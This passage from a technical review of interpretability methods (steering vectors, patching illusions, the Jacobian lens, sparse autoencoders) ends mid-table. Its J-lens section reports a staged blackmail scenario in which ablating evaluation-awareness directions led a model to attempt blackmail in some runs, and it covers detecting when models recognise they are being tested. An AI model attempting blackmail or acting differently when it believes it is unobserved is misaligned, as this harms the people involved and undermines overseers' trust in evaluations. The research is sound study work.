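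Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call other steering vectors more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too, and nobody has settled what counts as a basic feature. Vectors from gradient descent also steer better and damage the text less. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters would need to define naturalness precisely, defend the definition, and show that it excludes these counterexamples. Hewitt says such a definition may well exist.

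AxBench supports the claim about performance, because its trained directions scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. But a vector could change behaviour very effectively because it triggers responses that never occur in ordinary use, so high performance doesn't establish that a direction corresponds to a specific concept.

Under one possible definition, a steering vector is natural at a given strength if activations from ordinary text differ along it by that much. A researcher could then look for texts whose activations differ along v by as much as each of the four strengths, and check whether those texts differ in the corresponding way. If they did, that would be a serious problem for the linear representation hypothesis. The objection would be correct if no texts had activations that far apart along v. A difference of means is more likely to pass this test because it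 comes from real activations, although a large multiple of it could still fail.

Strength can also carry information when nobody has searched the network for odd directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence represented the token at each position by an order of magnitude instead of a direction.

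### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, for any steering vector, infinitely many others steer the model in the same way. So even when a vector has a consistent effect, they argue, we cannot tell from the model's behaviour which direction represents the concept.

Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in each output score per unit change in each number of the activation. For a small strength α:

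scores with steering ≈ scores without steering + αJv

Suppose a vector v₀ is in the null space of J, so Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀. The vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 7) from the sentiment example are such a pair, because neither reading depended on the third number.

The algebra is correct, but real models may not meet its conditions. J is different for every prompt, so the same v₀ has to be in the null space of every J. J also has far more rows than columns, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and an activation has only a few thousand numbers, so J's shape doesn't guarantee a nonzero null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that in practice the output depends appreciably on only a small share of the dimensions.

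Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that at least 93% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 86% in Qwen2.5 3B have no effect, but they based these figures on how activations varied over 200 prompts, not on J. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't reveal variation in more than 200 dimensions, out of 4,096 in Llama and 2,048 in Qwen. A direction along which activations never vary can still change the output when someone pushes activations along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the directions without variation match the null space of J.

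They then tested the prediction on generated text. For formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, they computed a difference-of-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. On 100 new prompts, they compared steering at the middle layer with v to steering there with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1, using classifiers to score each trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

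These low values could occur without a null space. If v has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2%, so the two vectors should have similar effects. The values are also close to 0.11, the average expected by chance between two independent sets of 100 scores with the same distribution.

The comparison would be even less informative if v itself hardly changed the classifier scores. The tables of classifier results compare steered text only with other steered text, so they don't show how much v changed the scores.

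Another test measured the distance between the model's output scores under different interventions. This time the random vectors were as long as v:

| Model and trait | Adding v to the unsteered model | Adding a perpendicular vector to v | Replacing v with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
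| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |

These results are evidence against the claim that most directions have no effect. If the perpendicular vector were in the null space, the middle column of distances would be close to zero. In Qwen, adding this vector changed the scores about as much as adding v did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that the middle distance is always 0.47 to 0.73 times the last one. Geometry is enough to explain this. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moves the activation by the length of v. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length moves it about √2 times as far, because the random vector is nearly perpendicular to v. If every direction affected the scores equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

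Llama's ratios are lower because v affects the scores more than a random vector does. For formality, combining the two effects at right angles gives √(119.1² + 64.4²) = 135, close to the measured 136.6. So v is special in Llama, although the test was meant to show that it isn't.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. In their most striking example, sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had similar effects (d = 0.19) despite a cosine of −0.54, which they describe as nearly opposite directions.

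The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the software may return a vector pointing either way along the same line. With the opposite sign, the cosine would have been +0.54, and two fairly similar vectors could be expected to have similar effects. If the experiment did use the sign that gives −0.54, the result is hard to explain as a real equivalence. If the vectors have equal length and their effects are linear, the part of the second vector perpendicular to v would have to raise sentiment about 1.8 times as much per unit of length as v does. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the classifier's scores much.

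In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above the threshold. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores for these traits. Since d divides by the spread of the scores, greater variance alone would tend to make d smaller.

Better evidence that behaviour doesn't pick out a unique direction comes from Braun's differently worded training prompts, which gave different vectors with similar effects.

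Comparing activations between texts can narrow the choice of directions. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of texts such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". It trains a small network to rebuild the difference between the two activations from as few concept changes as possible. The paper proves that this recovers the direction of each changing concept, up to scale, under several assumptions. These include that no two concepts always change together and that the activation has at least as many dimensions as there are changing concepts. The proof also assumes that the model represents concepts linearly, so it isn't evidence that the model does so.

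### The subspace patching illusion

Patching gives the researcher less freedom than steering, because it copies a value from another run of the model instead of adding an arbitrary amount. To patch along a direction v from text A into text B, a researcher replaces B's projection with A's:

h′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Here h_B is B's activation, p_A and p_B are the two projections, and v has length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even this operation can change the output through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

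Suppose each activation has two numbers, one along each of two directions. The first number is 1 if Mary's name comes first in a sentence and −1 if John's does, but no later layer depends on it. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *disconnected* and the second *dormant*.

Text A has the activation (1, 0) and text B has (−1, 0). Replacing B's whole activation with A's doesn't change the answer, because the second number stays at 0. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) lies halfway between the disconnected direction and the dormant one. Patching from A into B along v replaces B's projection onto v, −0.71, with A's, 0.71. This adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to B's activation and gives (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is now 1. Patching from B into A along v gives (0, −1), which moves the answer the other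 way.

On ordinary text, the answer never depends on the order of the names, so the model doesn't use v. Yet a probe could read the order from v, and patching along v changes the answer as if the order had changed. Ablation would be misleading too, because removing v from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which changes the second number as well as the first.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention layers pass along the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues still searched that MLP's neuron activations with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find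 a direction that changes the answer as intended when patched.

This problem is likely to occur in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds its output to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected. The table compares patches in the MLP with patches in the residual stream. A reduction of 100% means the patch removed the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one.

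| Patch | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP activation, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream still reduced the preference by 127.5% after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for steering because it usually takes place there.

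In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these effects reflect how networks distribute information over many neurons. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so in their view a good explanation may include such directions.

They also argue that the test, which removes a direction's disconnected part, can reject a genuine direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper that turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output always equals x. The genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), because the third number carries x to the output. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) again mixes a disconnected and a dormant direction. Patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (3, 2, 1), and the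 output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching the third number gives.

Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote but mistakenly expect it to strengthen their case.

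The mixed direction also passes the rescaled test, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, although not for the reason in the reply. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the directions' roles. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

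Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is more convincing. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch can halve the model's preference for the right name without changing its answer, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The original paper argues that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a consistent shift from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

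In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably works only for that pair. They say researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones.

Neither criticism affects the two-number example. It shows that a successful patch is not enough evidence that a model uses a direction, whatever the effect is called.

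### What follows for ordinary directions

Hewitt's experiments show that researchers can't assume a vector tested at one strength will have the same kind of effect at another. They don't show how often the effect changes, because they used gradient descent to find vectors with that property. Computing a difference of means involves no such optimization. The more freedom a search has, the weaker its success is as evidence about the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines a similar problem in work that matches networks to algorithms, where most researchers allow only linear maps although the definition of a match permits arbitrarily powerful ones.

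Some ordinary vectors show milder versions of these failures. The "angry" vector in the emotion experiments had different kinds of effects at high and low strength. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes an ordinary contrast vector that made models choose a harmful action both when researchers added it and when they subtracted it. Hewitt also cites two papers that found it difficult to steer reliably for several concepts at once. Other ordinary vectors, such as the one for "desperate", behave much as linearity predicts.

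Directions from different methods also seldom match. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. The direction for the matching concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This could mean the steering vectors don't represent their concepts, but the autoencoder's directions or their labels could also be wrong.

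Researchers can check an ordinary direction for the failures in the constructed examples. They can steer at several positive and negative strengths, and combine the vector with others. To find out whether the model uses the direction, they can patch or ablate it, but they also need to compare the altered activations with those from ordinary text. In the two-number example, a nonzero second number would have revealed the problem.

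## Directions named by the words they make a model say

Researchers found the steering vectors described so far by choosing a concept or task and then searching for a direction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead starts with every token in the model's vocabulary and computes, for each one, the direction in a middle layer that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

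### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's output matrix to a middle-layer activation. This gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. The method works fairly well near the end of the model. Earlier layers may store the same concept along a different direction, in which case the top tokens are often meaningless fragments.

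The J-lens adds a translation step, which the researchers compute once for each layer:

1. They run the model on a prompt and take the activation at layer ℓ and position t.
2. They compute a Jacobian, the matrix of rates of change from the argument about equivalent steering vectors. Here it relates this activation to the last layer's activations at position t and at every later position t′.
3. They average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data.
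4. They multiply an activation by the averaged matrix and apply the model's usual output step.

In symbols, where E stands for the average over prompts and positions:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

W_U is the output matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the output matrix uses the first number of the final activation as the score for "ant" and the second as the score for "spider". For a middle-layer activation of (3, 1), the logit lens gives "ant" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. Now suppose that, on average, the later layers turn each unit of the first number into two units of the second, and each unit of the second into one unit of the first. The J-lens then predicts a final activation of (1, 6), so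 "ant" scores 1 and "spider" scores 6. The J-lens vector for "spider" at this layer is (2, 0), and its dot product with (3, 1) gives the score of 6.

Averaging removes effects that depend on context. If a third number raised the score of "spider" in half of the prompts and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, that number would contribute nothing to the J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues want this because they are looking for what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

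*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that each J-lens vector is also the direction in which a small push raises its token's average score fastest. The same vector can therefore be used for both reading and steering. "Fastest" assumes that length is measured in the ordinary way, so Yao and colleagues' warning about geometry applies here too.

*J-Space* (2026), an online explainer, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" followed from layer 25 onward.

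Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known but unspoken intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered more of these concepts than the logit lens on all six, though only slightly more on two. The tuned lens, which learns a linear map that predicts the model's final output, did worse than both. It tends to give the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens's top token was already "red" at a depth where the J-lens did not yet show "Mars".

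### A name that comes from an effect

A researcher usually names a probe or a difference of means after the examples used to find it, and the name can be wrong, as happened with the probe for factuality. If a method learns directions without labels, someone has to look at the texts with high readings and guess what they have in common. *J-Space* points out that the J-lens needs no separate labelling step, because each vector belongs to a token from the start.

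The passages where a direction reads highest can suggest a different label from the words it makes the model say. Gurnee and colleagues describe a direction from a sparse autoencoder whose top J-lens tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Its highest readings came from scientific prose, including passages about neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so a reader might have labelled it "technical writing", but the passages also included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. The direction also had high readings on a staged blackmail scenario like the one in the emotion experiments. Suppressing it there reduced the number of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10.

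The J-lens label describes only a vector's effect on the model's output. Adding the "spider" vector makes the model more likely to say "spider" almost by definition. To show that the model uses that vector to reason about spiders, researchers have to predict a change in some other word in the model's output.

### Swapping one concept for another

To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers write the activation as some amount of the spider vector, plus some amount of the ant vector, plus a remainder at right angles to both. They exchange the two amounts and leave the remainder alone:

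h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two vectors, c contains the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. Suppose the spider vector is (1, 0, 0), the ant vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 2). The amounts are 2 and 0.5, because 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.3, 0.4, 0). Swapping them leaves the third coordinate unchanged and gives (1.7, 1.6, 2).

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the prompt or the answer. The researchers repeated the test on 50 such questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

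Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping answers, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the "spider" swap doesn't change the answer directly through an overlap between the vectors for "spider" and "8". If it did, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

A second control used directions found without the J-lens. For each intermediate concept, the researchers computed a difference of means from other prompts that imply it. They then split this direction into the best approximation they could build from 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights, and the remainder. They call the set of activations that such small combinations can produce the *J-space*. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance.

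They ran a similar test with 16 vectors on a simpler task, in which the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it. The table gives the share of successful swaps. A swap counted as successful in the naming task if the new item was among the model's top five predictions, and in the reasoning task if the matching answer was its top prediction.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step reasoning |
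|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent direction | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that direction | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the J-space amounts at their values from an unmodified run, and nearly all of the remaining effect disappeared. The larger part of the direction seems to work mainly by making later layers write the concept into the J-space.

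The naming results are less surprising than they look, because the researchers built the J-lens vectors to affect what the model says. The reasoning results are stronger evidence that the model uses these vectors, because the vector for one word changes the model's answer to a different word.

### Arithmetic and rhyme

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps. In the J-lens readings, 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers. The researchers checked these depths by patching, using differences between average activations instead of J-lens vectors. Changing the first intermediate value altered the answer only at around 71%, and changing the second did so at around 79%.

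In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with the same number instead favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A vector that only pushed the model towards larger numbers would not explain both results. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also produced 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

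The rhyme experiment tests whether a planned word affects the words before it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight". "Fight" was already among the top J-lens tokens at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". So the planned rhyme's vector influenced "morning" as well as the rhyme itself, though this is a single example.

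### When a swap changes nothing

If the France vector represents France in general, replacing it with the China vector should make the model answer any question about France as if it were about China. This worked for questions about the capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 worked for number words.

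Most failures occurred where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for their tokens.

Whether a model uses a direction depends on the task as well as the layer, so even a strong reading doesn't guarantee that the model is using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages that the prompt never named. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model named García Márquez, but after the researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one, it named Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in both tasks.

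### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens has a vector for each token, so concepts without a single-token name are hard to find. In the blackmail scenario, its top tokens included the fragments "black" and "ext". For such concepts, Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens", which averages activations from passages that stop just before the chosen word. Swapping the resulting Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German.

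*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead builds vectors for longer names from the J-lens. In 2,400 trials on each of five open models, it compared how often each method produced a clean swap, where the new answer replaces the original. The J-lens version produced clean swaps in 16 to 59% of trials, the template lens in 1 to 10%, and random directions only rarely.

A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts are related. For example, a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has connected the number to the legs. Some readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how common these are.

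In roughly the first third of the layers, most readings are noise. Either these layers hold no concepts that the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian fails to find them. Later work suggests that the noise comes at least partly from the method. The R-lens uses the same average but computes the Jacobian with modified gradients, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. In tests reported in *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, it recovered more intermediate concepts than the J-lens in all but the smallest models, including in the first half of the layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size, and proposed leaving out the other pairs as noise.

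The average also favours "coherent" features, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. These are roughly features where a small change grows through the layers and has a consistent effect across positions. The readings could therefore miss an important direction that has a large effect in only a few contexts, or opposite effects in different contexts.

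The J-space covers little of what the model represents. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. The results are therefore evidence that some directions stand for nameable concepts, but they don't show much about how the model stores everything else.

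### An outside assessment

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write a public review of the work. The reviewer considers the swaps in multi-step reasoning the best evidence and thinks they show that models store intermediate results as directions.

For factual questions, the reviewer considered a simpler explanation. A model might have one direction for everything French and combine it with "capital city" to get Paris or with "country" to get France, so it would not need to identify France before answering Paris. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well in the same layers. In Anthropic's experiments, however, swapping intermediates such as France was much more effective in the middle layers. The reviewer therefore thinks this explanation is unlikely, although the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in the reviewer's own replication.

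The reviewer found the rhyme and arithmetic results hard to explain in any other way, partly because patching without the J-lens identified the same layers in the arithmetic problem. The reviewer was also convinced by a game in which the model had chosen A, learned that the outcome made it happy or sad, and then had to repeat its choice or switch. "Repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-lens readings at the end of the prompt, and swapping the two changed the model's choice from repeating to switching and vice versa.

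The reviewer was more sceptical about the blackmail experiment. In 71% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in any run. After the researchers ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Ablation may have removed the model's recognition of the test, or only made it less likely to write those words. Writing different words could also change its behaviour, because each word a model writes affects what it writes next. The reviewer still expects some effect beyond the change in wording, because the unmodified model did not attempt blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

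The reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and give some false positives, because concepts don't correspond exactly to tokens and an average over ordinary text gives only a rough estimate of each direction. Errors should matter more in interventions than in readings, because ablating an inexact direction leaves part of the concept in place and steering with it adds something unrelated. The reviewer therefore recommends the J-lens more for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

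Tests of the J-lens as a detector support this caution. Gurnee and colleagues used the readings for "fictional" and "simulation" to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. The score agreed well with a tool that describes activations in sentences (AUROC 0.853). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied Anthropic's word list to a different model and tried to predict whether it would produce a particular marker. The median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531, close to chance. A longer word list raised it to 0.717, so a poor result can come from the choice of words as well as the lens.

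### Replications on open models

The reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts instead of 1,000. This model's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" often ranked highly on ambiguous sentences. In preliminary tests, steering away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. A model whose vocabulary lacks such tokens might represent the same concept, but no J-lens vector would reveal it.

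Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models. Its developers found it easy to push smaller models too far with swaps and got better results by changing fewer layers.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, another open model. Intervening on the directions of target tokens corrected 11 answers, while intervening on random directions or those of unrelated tokens corrected none. In the middle layers, the J-lens identified 25 prompts on which the model suppressed what it knew, only slightly more than the logit lens, which identified 21 of them. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extended the interventions to models that also process images. In 40 questions that required identifying a country from its flag and then naming its capital, changing only the representation of the country could redirect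 the final answer.

*MicroLens* (2026) shows how narrow the range of usable layers can be. Gemma-3-4B was asked for the opposite of "undue", which is "due". Swapping "undue" for "rural" at four times the normal strength changed the answer to "urban", but only in layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens showed only formatting tokens at the position being changed. From layer 21 onwards, changing that position had no effect because the necessary information had already reached later positions. For another pair, "comfortable" and "unfold", no layer worked, because "comfortable" first appeared among the top five J-lens tokens at layer 23. A swap may therefore fail because the J-lens detects the concept too late, even if the model used a direction for it earlier.

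## Directions found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns thousands or millions of directions from a language model's activations alone. Researchers then try to work out what each direction means. Probes and steering vectors instead require a researcher to choose a concept first, and the J-lens is limited to words in the model's vocabulary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

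An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Researchers call each entry of z a latent. Each latent has an encoder direction, which reads the activation much as a linear probe does, and a decoder direction. The approximation ĥ is the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a fixed offset. Together, the decoder directions form the SAE's dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", although they may not match the features the model itself represents.

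Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of latents, so that only a few are active at once. Without the second term, a good reconstruction would mean little because, as *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out, the model's own coordinates already reconstruct every activation perfectly.

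Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per activation across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations using only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages general concepts to appear there.

The pentagon example shows why researchers expected sparsity to recover a model's own features. One of the five feature directions is (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary that contains this direction can represent the feature with one latent at strength 1, while a dictionary that contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two latents with a total strength of 1.26. Both reconstruct the feature perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the first. If activations really are sums of a few features from a large set, training with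 this penalty on millions of activations should move the dictionary's directions towards those features.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. It reported millions of features, including ones for San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin, lithium and function calls in computer code. The best-known feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when the company turned this feature up, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

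The name fits the feature's strongest activations better than its weaker ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the time the feature is active. Steering sets the feature to a high value, where the name fits, so its success doesn't show that the name also fits weaker activations. A weak activation is poor evidence that the text is about the bridge.

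### What a good reconstruction shows

Researchers often judge an SAE by its explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. A high value doesn't require finding any features. *StefanHex's Shortform* sorted activations into clusters and replaced each activation with its cluster's average. This explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs do, without splitting activations into a sum of features.

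Small reconstruction errors can also greatly impair the model. According to Bushnaq, replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstructions usually makes a model predict text only as well as one trained with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power. This damage looks small on a common score because the score compares it with the damage from deleting the activations entirely. In an example from the discussion under Bushnaq's post, the model's prediction loss is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE and 13 with the activations deleted. The SAE is then said to have "recovered" about 90% of the loss, even though an increase from 2 to 3 means the model predicts text much less well.

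A more direct test is to build artificial activations from known features and check whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, to match how the data was made. They then compared each true direction with its closest latent, using a cosine similarity of 0.8 as the threshold for a match.

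When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. In a second setting, some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. There, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

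The second result is less bad than it looks because the SAEs mostly recovered the most common features. The features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. TopK could therefore miss most of the features and still describe most of what happens in the activations, but it would be less useful for finding rare behaviours.

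Frequency can't explain the first result, where all the features were equally common. TopK's success there shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed because of how they learn.

Korznikov and colleagues expect real activations to be even harder, because real features are correlated. But their test has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. The calculation used earlier for LLaMA-2 gives interference of about 0.45 on each reading for 20 active features in 100 dimensions, but only about 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions.

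Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only when a general one such as "animal" is. They scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and lower if there are false alarms or missed cases. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974.

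Matryoshka was the best design in that work, but it came last of four when Korznikov and colleagues tested their own SAEs on the same benchmark. The two groups used different training settings and measures, so neither ranking is strong evidence of how the designs compare in general.

In both artificial tests, every feature is a direction by construction, but the SAEs still miss or distort many features. An SAE's failure on a real model is therefore weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the stronger claim that the bottleneck is in the SAEs, "not in the representation hypothesis". Their data can't support that claim for real models, because it was designed to satisfy the hypothesis.

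### Frozen baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different kind of test for SAEs trained on real models. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had one part held at or near random values during training. If the standard scores measure whether an SAE has found real features, the ordinary SAEs should score much better.

They used three baselines. One fixes the decoder directions at random values, another fixes the encoder directions, and the third, which they call soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

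| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
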